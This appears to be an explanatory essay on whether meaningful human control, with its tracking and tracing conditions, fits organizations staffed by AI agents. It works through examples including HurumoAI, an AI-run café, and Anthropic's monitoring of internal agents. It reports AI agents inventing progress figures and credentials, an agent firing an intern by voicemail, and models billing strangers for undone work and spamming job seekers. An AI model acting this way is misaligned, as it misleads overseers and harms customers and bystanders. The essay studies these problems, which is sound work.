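# Is Meaningful Human Control the Right Standard for Organizations Staffed by AI?

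## AI-staffed organizations and what a standard of control is for

An automated system meets the standard of meaningful human control when its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, and when at least one person understands the system and can properly bear responsibility for what it does. Campaigners brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers then applied it to self-driving cars, care robots and software that advises officials. More recently, the standard has been extended to firms and public agencies where AI agents do most of the work. It is much less clear whether it suits these organizations, or what it should achieve there.

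An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that someone has given a goal and the means to pursue it, such as an email account or a payment card. An AI-staffed organization is a firm or agency with few or no human employees, in which agents do most of the work and make most of the operating decisions, meaning daily ones such as whom to hire or which claim to refuse. People may own such an organization and write its statement of purpose without directing it. Human direction means that people can set and change what an organization pursues, and that its conduct changes accordingly. If an owner rewrites the mission and the agents carry on as before, the owner does not direct the organization in this sense.

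### How far practice has come

The journalist Evan Ratliff started a company of this kind, HurumoAI, in June 2025. Apart from him, every co-founder and employee was an agent, as he explained in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*. The agents had job titles, phone numbers and accounts on the office chat, and their main task was to build an app. They also made things up. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, recounts how Ash, the agent serving as chief technology officer, reported in detail that mobile performance was up 40 percent when no development work had taken place. Kyle, the co-chief executive, claimed a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment, neither of which existed. Once an agent had invented something, it kept the claim in its memory and later repeated it as fact. Ratliff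 guessed that about a tenth of what the agents told him was fabricated, and he spent much of his time working out which claims were false.

The company did produce a working prototype within three months, but the problem was in the second half of human direction. Ratliff could give any instruction he liked, but he learned the results mostly from the agents themselves, and Ash's report would have read the same even if no one had written any code. The agents also acted on a remark he hadn't meant as an instruction. When he joked about a company offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours planning one and used up $30 of computing credit before he shut them down.

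The tenth is unreliable as a current error rate because it was an impression rather than a count and predates newer tools. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* (2025) summarized Ratliff's account of the fabricated reports on 16 November 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Founders quoted in The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) credit Opus 4.5, among other tools, with changing what a start-up can do without staff.

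On 18 April 2026, the start-up Andon Labs put an AI agent named Mona in charge of a Stockholm café with real customers. According to Business Today (2026), Mona set the menu prices, hired the staff, managed the accounts and applied for the food permits. People make and serve the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that by early May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's own list of mishaps, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and then 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones. The baristas could easily see these mistakes, and they put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them too. HurumoAI had no such staff to notice a false progress report.

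The café fits the definition in how decisions are made, but only partly in how work is done. Fortune (2026) quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, as referring to zero human "decision-makers", which is a narrower claim than zero humans. A conventional company is also behind the agent, though a Delaware draft bill of June 2026 would create a legal entity that an AI agent manages.

Large firms are also moving toward AI staffing, one task at a time. The best figures come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4 on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement)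 to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic reports no area of this work at AL5.

About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Software screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A separate system checked the agents' activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week were referred to people. Staff also supervise the tasks they assign, but people see very few of the agents' individual actions.

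Anthropic concedes that its index has weaknesses. There is no standard method for such measurements, and AI systems helped rate the AI's work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to an Anthropic co-founder in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic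 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Newer and smaller cases keep appearing. Two founders in Helsinki who had built two automated biotech labs themselves told The Irish Times that an agent is now managing the construction of another. The agent has a budget of roughly $500,000 and is responsible for buying instruments and instructing contractors. An investor told the same paper about a company with a drug in animal testing and no employees, though the story is second-hand and was told without names. In New York, CellCog has one human founder and 13 AI workers, according to NTV's *Yöneticileri masada yemek yiyordu. Yapay zeka ajanları kendi aralarında ne konuştu?* (2026). These accounts come mostly from founders and investors, who have reasons to make their companies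 sound more automatic than they are. A London founder whose only human staff are himself and his partner raised a recurring complaint that the agents' output, much of it produced overnight, can exhaust the people who have to check it.

### The responsibility gap and the phrase's origin in arms control

If an agent in such an organization does serious harm, it may be hard to say who is to blame. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they could have foreseen what it would do and prevented it. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, and past some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does, so neither can fairly be blamed.

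In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow applied this idea to weapons and considered who could be responsible for the deaths they cause. He argued that the programmers cannot control what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to attack, that the officer who sent it out did not choose the target either, and that nothing done to the machine would count as punishment. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

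Harm by an unpredictable machine leaves a responsibility gap only when people took reasonable care and the harm still came as a surprise. If an investor had put money into HurumoAI because of Ash's 40 percent figure, there would have been no gap. Ratliff would have been to blame for passing the figure on, since he knew that his agents invented things. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, use the term more loosely, for situations in which attributing responsibility to people is inherently difficult. Their usage includes cases where someone is to blame but nobody can work out who. Better records might resolve those cases, but they would not help with Sparrow's.

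Arms control is also where the demand for control took its present form. From 2013, the British organization Article 36 circulated papers urging that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The reasoning is clearest in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing that Heather Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36 for delegates to United Nations weapons talks in Geneva in April 2016. It starts from the premises that force applied by a machine with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

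According to Roff and Moyes, human control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology; a user with accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action, with the possibility of intervening; and accountability to a certain standard. Many states preferred the language of meaningful human control to a ban. Abbink and colleagues explain that it left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid the old dispute over what "autonomous" means. The idea then spread to other systems whose actions affect people's interests, and philosophers restated it as two conditions, tracking and tracing.

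### Four purposes

In the weapons debate, the thing that needed controlling was identifiable as an attack, but an office that makes thousands of small decisions a day has no obvious counterpart. As an example with invented numbers, a benefits agency has 20 people and 500 AI agents. The agents decide 10,000 claims a day. They approve 8,000, all correctly, and refuse 2,000, of which 100 are wrong. The error rate is 1 percent across all decisions and 5 percent among refusals, and every error denies money to someone entitled to it.

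One purpose of a standard of control in this agency is to keep the agency under human direction. Suppose the legislature extends the benefit to people who care for a sick relative. Humans still direct the agency if the agents start approving carers' claims when the new rule takes effect, and keep to the old rule if the legislature changes its mind. The 100 wrong refusals don't count against human direction unless they show that the agents are pursuing something other than the scheme's purpose, because an office can follow its instructions and still make mistakes. This purpose is close to what Abbink and colleagues call the political ideal behind meaningful human control, that society should keep some control over the course of its technology.

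They set beside it a moral ideal, that individuals keep control and responsibility within a complex system, but someone can be responsible for a system that nobody directs. If a director knowingly installs agents whose criteria nobody will be able to alter afterwards, she is fairly held responsible for everything that follows, even though neither she nor anyone else has any direction over it. Writing one employee's name under all 2,000 refusals doesn't achieve even responsibility in the relevant sense. It gives the claimants someone to be angry at, but blaming the employee for the 100 errors is still unfair if she could neither foresee nor prevent them.

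A standard might instead exist to protect the people affected. A claimant whom the agency has wrongly refused most urgently needs someone to reopen the case and pay, which can happen whether or not anyone deserves blame. Protection can also come from outside the agents' work. At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an agent named Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune reports that the company is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. That shields them from some of the agent's bad decisions without giving any person more control over how Luna runs the shop. At HurumoAI, by contrast, an agent fired the one human intern by voicemail and then messaged her as if she still worked there.

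The remaining purpose is preventing harm, and it fits least well with human control. If new agents cut the wrong refusals from 100 a day to 10, that is a gain whether or not a human is in charge. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge the concern that there may even be a duty to replace human operators where machines protect people better. Human direction also doesn't guarantee that harm stays low. In a small self-published test, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and let them run for 72 hours. In pursuit of that human-set aim, one model billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and another harvested about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The company voided the invoices, and no model earned anything.

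The surest way for the agency to protect claimants from wrongful refusal would be to refuse no one. That would spare the 100 people wrongly refused each day, but it would also pay 1,900 people a day who aren't entitled, at the public's expense and against the legislature's purpose for the scheme. Or suppose the agents improve until every refusal is correct, and the staff then discover that they can no longer change the criteria. No claimant is worse off until the legislature votes to include carers and the agents keep refusing them.

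## Tracking and tracing, the two conditions of meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for meaningful human control of automated systems in general. Agents that keep refusing carers after the law has changed fail one of them, the tracking condition. The two philosophers started from weapons. Governments and campaigners had agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control" without a theory of what it meant, so engineers could not derive design rules from it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended an existing theory of when a person controls her own actions to systems made up of people and machines.

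### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out that theory in a 1998 book. Roughly, a person has guidance control of an action when it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. "Mechanism" here means little more than the way the action came about, such as through ordinary deliberation rather than a seizure.

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the idea with a car. He turns the wheel to go right, and the car goes right. Unknown to him, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He could not have made it go anywhere else, but he steered it to the right for his own reasons, and the fault played no part. Fischer thinks moral responsibility requires only this kind of control, which depends on how the action actually came about.

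What-if questions are still useful because they show what kind of mechanism was at work. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate the test with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. Suppose the ticket had cost $5 million and she had thought about it in the same way. If she would have recognized that this was too much, her thinking is at least weakly receptive to reasons. But if she would have refused to pay $5 million and yet been willing to pay $6 million, something is wrong with her thinking. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the reasons she would recognize form an understandable pattern and include some moral ones. She must also be able to act on the reasons she recognizes. They require only one imaginable case in which she does so, because they think that anyone who can act on one good reason can act on any.

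The mechanism must also be the person's own, because someone could have secretly manipulated her brain to make her respond well to reasons. In Fischer's view, she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. This requires her to believe, based on evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to her because of them. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she has relied on chance, and she can't blame the coin for the result.

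### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main step is to count the machine as part of the mechanism. If a commander acts through a weapon system, or a minister through 500 agents, the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures has to respond to reasons.

They take their definition of "respond" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer watches Federer reach match point in the Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Federer then wins the real match. The viewer's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. According to Nozick, he didn't know that Federer had won, because a belief is knowledge only if it tracks the facts. The invented progress report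 at HurumoAI didn't track the facts either.

Tracking applies this pattern to conduct. Let R be the human reason that ought to govern what a system does, and B the behaviour that R calls for. The system tracks R if both of these hold:

- If R were the relevant reason, the system would do B.
- If a different reason, R′, took its place, the system would do B′, the behaviour that R′ calls for.

The behaviour has to change in the way the new reason requires, not just change somehow. The system must also track the facts, since a weapon that can't tell whether children are present can't carry out a commander's decision to spare them. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's full statement, a decision-making system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect.

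A system can have a good record without tracking the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes, but was relying on the snow in the pictures. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits agent could similarly learn to refuse claims with short medical letters, because most of the weak claims in the old files had short letters. Its decisions would look sound until it refused an ill claimant whose doctor had written only two lines.

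Counting the machine as part of the mechanism also makes the standard stricter than Fischer's theory, its source. Fischer's driver has guidance control despite the broken steering, because his own deliberation works and the fault never affects what he does. Similarly, a minister might want exactly what her agents already do, though nobody can redirect them. Fischer's theory might still leave her responsible for the refusals. But her agency fails the tracking condition, on its natural reading, because the refusals would stay the same if she wanted something else. The stricter test is the right one for human direction, because people need to be able to change an organization's course even when they don't currently want to.

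No system responds correctly every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a reasonable threshold for reliability. An objection that Todd and Tognazzini raised against guidance control suggests that a good average can hide specific failures. They imagine Tony, who sees that causing pain is a reason not to slap people but, inexplicably, can't see this when the person is you. He passes Fischer and Ravizza's test, which doesn't require a perfect pattern of recognizing reasons, but it seems unfair to blame him for slapping you when he could not see the reason against it. One repair Todd and Tognazzini consider is to require that the person could recognize the reason actually present.

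The example agency could have a Tony problem. Its agents decide 99 percent of claims correctly, which may be good enough if the 100 daily errors are scattered at random. But if all 100 fall on people whose doctors write in a foreign language, the agents don't respond to those people's evidence at all, and the high overall accuracy doesn't help them. A sensible threshold would therefore apply to each kind of reason separately, and would require more than one success to show that agents can act on a reason. Fischer and Ravizza assume that someone who can act on one reason can act on all of them, but this is contested even for people, and there are no good grounds for extending it to software.

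Tracking doesn't guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon tracks her bad reasons, and she is plainly culpable. Their definition requires a system to track relevant human reasons, but leaves whose reasons those are to further argument.

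### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone. We still hold him responsible, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. They follow responsibility back from the harm to an earlier moment when the person had control.

With complex machines, responsibility may trace back to an earlier failure by someone other than the operator. Airliners have systems that swerve automatically to avoid a collision, and pilots defer to them by default in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, responsibility for a crash can trace back to that omission. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in a way he could not have discovered, responsibility traces to that person.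 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers owe users a system that users can check.

The tracing condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who meets two requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her morally responsible for those effects.

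Tracing requires that the same person both understand the system and accept moral responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that the commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap here, even though the programmers know what the commanders don't and everyone means well.

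The phrase "in a position to understand" could badly weaken the condition, since a director with an unread manual on her shelf is arguably in a position to understand her system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of commanders suggests a more demanding reading, because they say that official duties are not enough without training and a sound grasp of the technology. They also see tracing as a way to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, not only as a way to find someone to blame afterwards. An unread manual does not help anyone prevent harm.

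### Proximal and distal reasons

A person usually has several reasons for wanting a machine to do something. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges these reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and close to a single action, like the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and further from the action, like the plan to get home safely. The laws and values of a society are more distal than personal plans. The scale ranks reasons relative to one another and doesn't measure time, so someone steering a rover on Mars has a proximal reason even though the command takes about 14 minutes to arrive. In the benefits agency, the reason to refuse a particular claim is proximal and the purpose of the scheme is distal.

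Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to dual-mode cars, which either the driver or the software can steer. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the road, and the driver died. The company said in its defence that he had not been watching as he was supposed to. The car was under control with respect to his proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car could not act on that intention because its sensors did not detect the lorry. It had also been unable to detect earlier that he was in no state to take over, so it didn't slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation can increase human control if it makes the car more responsive to the reasons that matter.

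They also sketch a rule for conflicts between reasons, under which a system acts on a proximal reason only if no more distal reason conflicts with it. In one of their stories, Lucy distrusts the autopilot and is driving home manually through fog. The car leaves her in control until it swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. John reaches the same wreck and wants to drive past. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue outranks his plan to go home.

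On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account, the car is still under the control of the society that made the law, though most people would say that John has lost control of it. They accept that a company or a state can also be a controller, and they don't insist on this ranking, since a different rule could give drivers more freedom. In the benefits agency, this ranking would require the agents to disregard a supervisor who tells them to refuse more claims before Friday to meet a target, if the extra refusals went against the purpose of the scheme.

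An AI agent can fail to track a distal reason even when none of its actions is obviously wrong on its own. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over the week the refusals fall disproportionately on them. The leader is committed to supervising her students and would reject that pattern if she saw it. Checking whether an agent tracks distal reasons therefore requires looking at many of its decisions together.

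### Why nobody has to approve each act

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. This is easy to miss, partly because campaigners first demanded control over individual attacks. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, two critics of autonomous weapons whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) credited Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven with introducing meaningful human control and described its major principle as requiring humans to have the final say over lethal choices.

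Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a person can control an outcome from a distance, through technology, without being its immediate cause. They agree up to a point with Mark Roorda, who argued that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures can keep sufficient control over a weapon even when no operator is involved at the moment of attack. They object only that he trusts existing procedures too much. A rule that requires a general to assess the weapon doesn't make him able to do so. He would have to judge, among other things, how well it can comply with the law where it will be used, whether the enemy could take over its software and whether his staff could switch it off at once.

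Approval may still be necessary where a system can't track the relevant reasons without it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of 2018 could not reliably tell civilians from fighters, and that they would be outside meaningful human control if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. Another remedy is to change the environment. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane, and a benefits agency could send claims with conflicting medical evidence straight to its staff.

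For AI agents, Baum and colleagues add that reviewing every action turns the work back into a series of individual human decisions, which defeats the purpose of delegating it. Reviewing only aggregate results afterwards is too coarse to protect what the person in charge cares about. They propose that people set an agent's purposes and limits in advance and revise them after inspecting what it has done.

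### A minister changes the scheme

Suppose the example agency pays people who are too ill to work, and its agents refuse anyone who has worked in the past month. Of the 2,000 refusals a day, 300 are made for that reason alone. Of these 300 claimants, 260 have a small part-time job and the other 40 have done an unpaid trial shift. All 300 refusals are correct under the existing purpose, so none of them is among the 100 errors. A new minister, acting within her powers, then decides that the scheme should also help people return to work gradually. The agency tells its agents that a part-time job is no longer a reason to refuse someone.

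If the agents track the new purpose, they will approve all 300 and go on refusing people who aren't ill, so refusals will fall to 1,700 a day. That total is weak evidence by itself, because agents that approved 300 of the refused claimants at random would produce it too. The agency can get better evidence by running one day's claims twice, once under each purpose, and comparing the decisions claim by claim. The decisions should differ on the 300 and agree on the other 9,700. The agency should also vary the facts. Under the old purpose, removing the part-time job from one of the 260 files should turn the refusal into an approval, and changing the claimant's surname should make no difference.

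The 40 people with trial shifts are the harder test, because the agency's instruction didn't mention them. Agents that approve the 260 and refuse the 40 miss the purpose even though they follow the instruction, since a trial shift is a very clear step back to work. Baum and colleagues also require that a revision reach the agents reliably, and quickly enough that the next inspection doesn't examine decisions from before the change.

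Tracing requires one suitable person, and the agency's director is the obvious candidate, so the minister doesn't need to know how a language model works. The director would have to know how a change of purpose reaches the agents, which kinds of claim they tend to get wrong, and what a wrong refusal does to someone who needs the money for rent. She would also have to accept that the claimant may rightly blame her for it. She doesn't need to have read any of the 1,700 refusals. An engineer at the supplier may know the agents far better, but he doesn't meet the condition if he doesn't realize that anyone could hold him responsible for refusals.

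### Passing one condition and failing the other

An agency can pass tracking and fail tracing. Suppose the company that built the agents has closed, and the agents have rewritten their own instructions many times since. After the minister's change, outside auditors run the claims twice and find that exactly the right 300 decisions have changed, including the 40. But none of the 20 staff knows how the agents get from a purpose to a refusal, or what sort of claim would confuse the agents, and the files from which the staff could have learned this disappeared with the company. The staff think of their job as answering the telephone. The auditors know how the agents handled one day's claims, but they neither built the system nor run it.

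People do direct this agency, at least for now. But if the agents mishandle a kind of claim that nobody has seen before, there may be no one to blame. Whoever kept them running would resemble the drunk driver if she had known of the danger, but after years of good results and a clean audit, she may not have been reckless. Nobody in the agency is equipped to look for the problem before it does harm.

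In the reverse case, a director understands her agents very well. She knows that their criteria are fixed and that the supplier will need 60 working days to change them. She wants the minister's new purpose to succeed, but shutting the agents down would stop 8,000 correct approvals a day, so she keeps them running and accepts that the people they refuse will hold her responsible. Tracing is satisfied but tracking fails. By the time the new version arrives, the agents have refused 18,000 claims that the new purpose would have allowed. Tracking would fail even if she preferred the old rule, because the agents would refuse the same claims whatever she wanted.

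She could repair the failure without changing the agents. If they record the reason for each refusal, her staff can pick out the 300 every morning and approve them by hand, which comes to 15 claims per person. The tracking condition applies to the people and the machines together, so the agency would then track the new purpose even though the agents still don't. If the agents record only "not eligible", her staff would have to search all 2,000 refusals to find the 300, or 100 files per person every day.

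## The objection that the standard is too vague

Critics who find meaningful human control too vague often mean that nobody has specified which human reasons a system should respond to, and whose. An engineer who wants the benefits agents to satisfy the tracking condition needs to know both. Other critics mean that the term has too many senses, or that talking about control at all distracts from more serious problems.

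### Many meanings and many purposes

Each word in "meaningful human control" is ambiguous. "Meaningful" may describe the control, which rules out a clerk who clicks "confirm" on refusals she can't assess. It may also describe the person, which calls for someone qualified, such as a doctor for the medical files. "Human" could refer to the engineer who built the agents, the director who runs them, the claimant or the legislature. It could also describe a style of control, so that agents that weighed claims the way a humane official does might count as under human control with no official involved. "Control" could apply to the agents' refusals, the old case files from which the agents learned, or the decision to use agents for benefits at all.

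Many writers don't say which sense they intend. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of how writers use the phrase, found 103 passages that took no position on whether it was a suitable guiding principle, 59 that endorsed it and 6 that criticized it, some of them for vagueness. The low number of critical passages is only weak evidence that the phrase is clear, because most passages only mentioned it descriptively.

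Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions remove much of this ambiguity. For example, having humane agents would not be enough to meet the standard, because the tracing condition requires a person who understands them. But the conditions don't settle what the control is for, which Davidovic (2023) thinks has to be settled first. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, she identifies five purposes and argues that each calls for a different institutional design.

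Suppose the example agency can afford one more employee and wants her to add human control. If the purpose is safety and precision, she should work wherever tests show that she prevents the most errors, and if she prevents none, she should not be there. If the purpose is responsibility, Davidovic allows more freedom in placing her, and even an arbitrary assignment may be enough if it is clear. The tracing condition is stricter because it also requires her to understand the agents, which a clear assignment doesn't ensure. If the purpose is dignity, most accounts require a person to make the final decision, which would give her about 14 seconds for each of the 2,000 refusals in an eight-hour day. For democratic engagement and consent, she might explain the agents' criteria to claimants so that they can challenge them. For institutional stability, the appearance of control may be enough, and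 her signature on the letters might provide it.

Davidovic's remedy is to state the purpose of control whenever one calls for it. That is good advice, but her list of purposes leaves out human direction. Democratic engagement comes closest, but she uses it to mean that the people affected understand a system well enough to accept or challenge it. They could do that even if nobody could change the system's goals. An employee hired to provide human direction would have yet another job, which is to pass each change in the law on to the agents and check that their decisions had changed.

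### Four people who want different things

Even when the purpose is settled, the engineer doesn't know whose reasons to build in. Baum and colleagues observe that the framework leaves this open and that what the control amounts to depends on the answer.

Suppose 400 of the agency's 2,000 daily refusals rest on conflicting medical evidence, and these 400 include 80 of the 100 errors. A taxpayer wants no money to go to anyone who isn't entitled to it, so she is content for the agents to refuse all 400, as they do now. A claimant wants the benefit of the doubt and would have them approve all 400. A caseworker thinks staff should hold these claims and write to the doctors, which takes ten working days. The minister, who has promised everyone a same-day answer, would approve the 200 claims with the stronger evidence, 70 of which come from entitled people, and refuse the rest.

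| Whose policy | What happens to the 400 claims | Wrong refusals a day | Wrong payments a day | New waits a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | Agents refuse all | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Minister | Agents approve the stronger 200 | 30 | 130 | 0 |
| Claimant | Agents approve all | 20 | 320 | 0 |
| Caseworker | Staff check all (and make no mistakes) | 20 | 0 | 400 |

If a reason is whatever moves someone, each of these systems could count as tracking reasons, because each could follow the wishes of one of the four people and change when those wishes changed. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that this is the wrong sense of "reason". In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. That is her motivating reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, and if the day will stay dry, she has no such reason to take the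 umbrella.

Earlier writers had mostly described tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp replies that the standard owes part of its appeal to theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, and that those theories have to be about normative reasons. A drug addict, for example, acts on strong motivating reasons but lacks control because she can't act on the facts that count in favour of stopping.

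On this view, the agents should respond to facts such as a claimant being too ill to work, public money being limited, and a long wait being able to push someone into debt. All four people in the example have a point, and a system that ignored the facts behind any of their views would track badly.

Facts like these raise another problem, because they may not be any particular person's reasons. If a man should visit a woman because she is his mother, a stranger doesn't share that reason. If he should visit her only because it would make her happy, anyone who could cheer her up as much has the same reason. Philosophers call the first kind of reason agent-relative and the second agent-neutral. Classical utilitarians, who judge actions by how much happiness they produce, think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, a claimant's hardship is as much a reason for the engineer as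 for the director. We then can't tell which of the two controls the agents, or is responsible for what they do, from the fact that the agents respond to that hardship. Some defenders of the standard had expected tracking to help with this.

Veluwenkamp sees several ways out. Defenders could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would set them against a widely held family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. He prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible, so that tracking requires only a response to the relevant reasons, whoever has them. (Another reply ties reasons to roles, since a minister has reasons as minister that an engineer lacks.)

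His preferred solution may work for responsibility, but it could undermine human direction. Suppose the legislature votes not to pay carers, despite excellent reasons to pay them. Agents that responded only to the merits would pay them anyway. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a similar worry with a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. It isn't obvious that the car should refuse, even though the trip is a terrible idea. For a public agency, the best answer is probably to treat a valid vote, even an unwise one, as a reason for officials to act. The agents can then track normative reasons and still change course when the legislature does.

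### When the reasons run out

Kozlovski's main argument is that often no single action is the right one, even after someone has weighed all the good reasons. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it often doesn't.

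The policies in the table are in a similar position. Moving from the taxpayer's policy to the minister's spares 70 people a wrong refusal and adds 130 wrong payments, or about 1.9 for each person spared. Moving on to the claimant's policy spares only 10 more people and adds another 190 wrong payments, or 19 for each. Many people would accept the first exchange and reject the second, but no fact about illness, rent or public money determines the exact rate at which to stop. Some theorists suggest that software should make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle a choice, but Kozlovski thinks this could make the software much less useful. In the agency, making no recommendation would be the caseworker's policy, with 4,000 people waiting at any time.

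Kozlovski also doesn't think that existing proposals for choosing between reasons solve the problem. Tracking only normative reasons doesn't help, because these are the reasons that leave the choice open. Limiting the situations a system may consider removes some reasons, but the rest can still conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of proximal and distal reasons could settle every conflict if each reason could be given a number, but Kozlovski doubts that a common unit exists. He imagines an officer dealing with a mutiny who must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Software could calculate the best punishment only by using weights that somebody had invented.

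The tracking condition still excludes a great many bad systems, even though it doesn't settle every case. Suppose the agents approved the 200 doubtful claims with the weaker evidence and refused the stronger ones. They would make 90 wrong refusals and 190 wrong payments a day, which is worse on both counts than the minister's policy. None of the four people has any reason to want that, so the agents would fail the condition. Agents that decided claims by surname would fail it too.

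Somebody then has to choose among the rest. Kozlovski discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, she can commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason to prefer it. A state has procedures for such commitments. A legislature passes a statute, and a minister sets policy within it. If the minister's policy is lawful, the system that follows it is the one that tracks the relevant reasons, provided the system would switch to another of the remaining options if she or a successor lawfully chose that instead. The other three people still have a claim on her when she chooses, and the facts of each claimant's illness still govern his own case. But her authority to make the final decision comes from constitutional law, not from the theory of tracking. In a private firm, the owner usually has that authority, within legal limits that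 protect customers and staff.

### Attempts to make the standard usable

Engineers have tried to turn the two conditions into something they can build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties of a system under such control:

- It has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, as well as a technical description of what it can do.
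- The people and the AI agents in it have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation.
- Each person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
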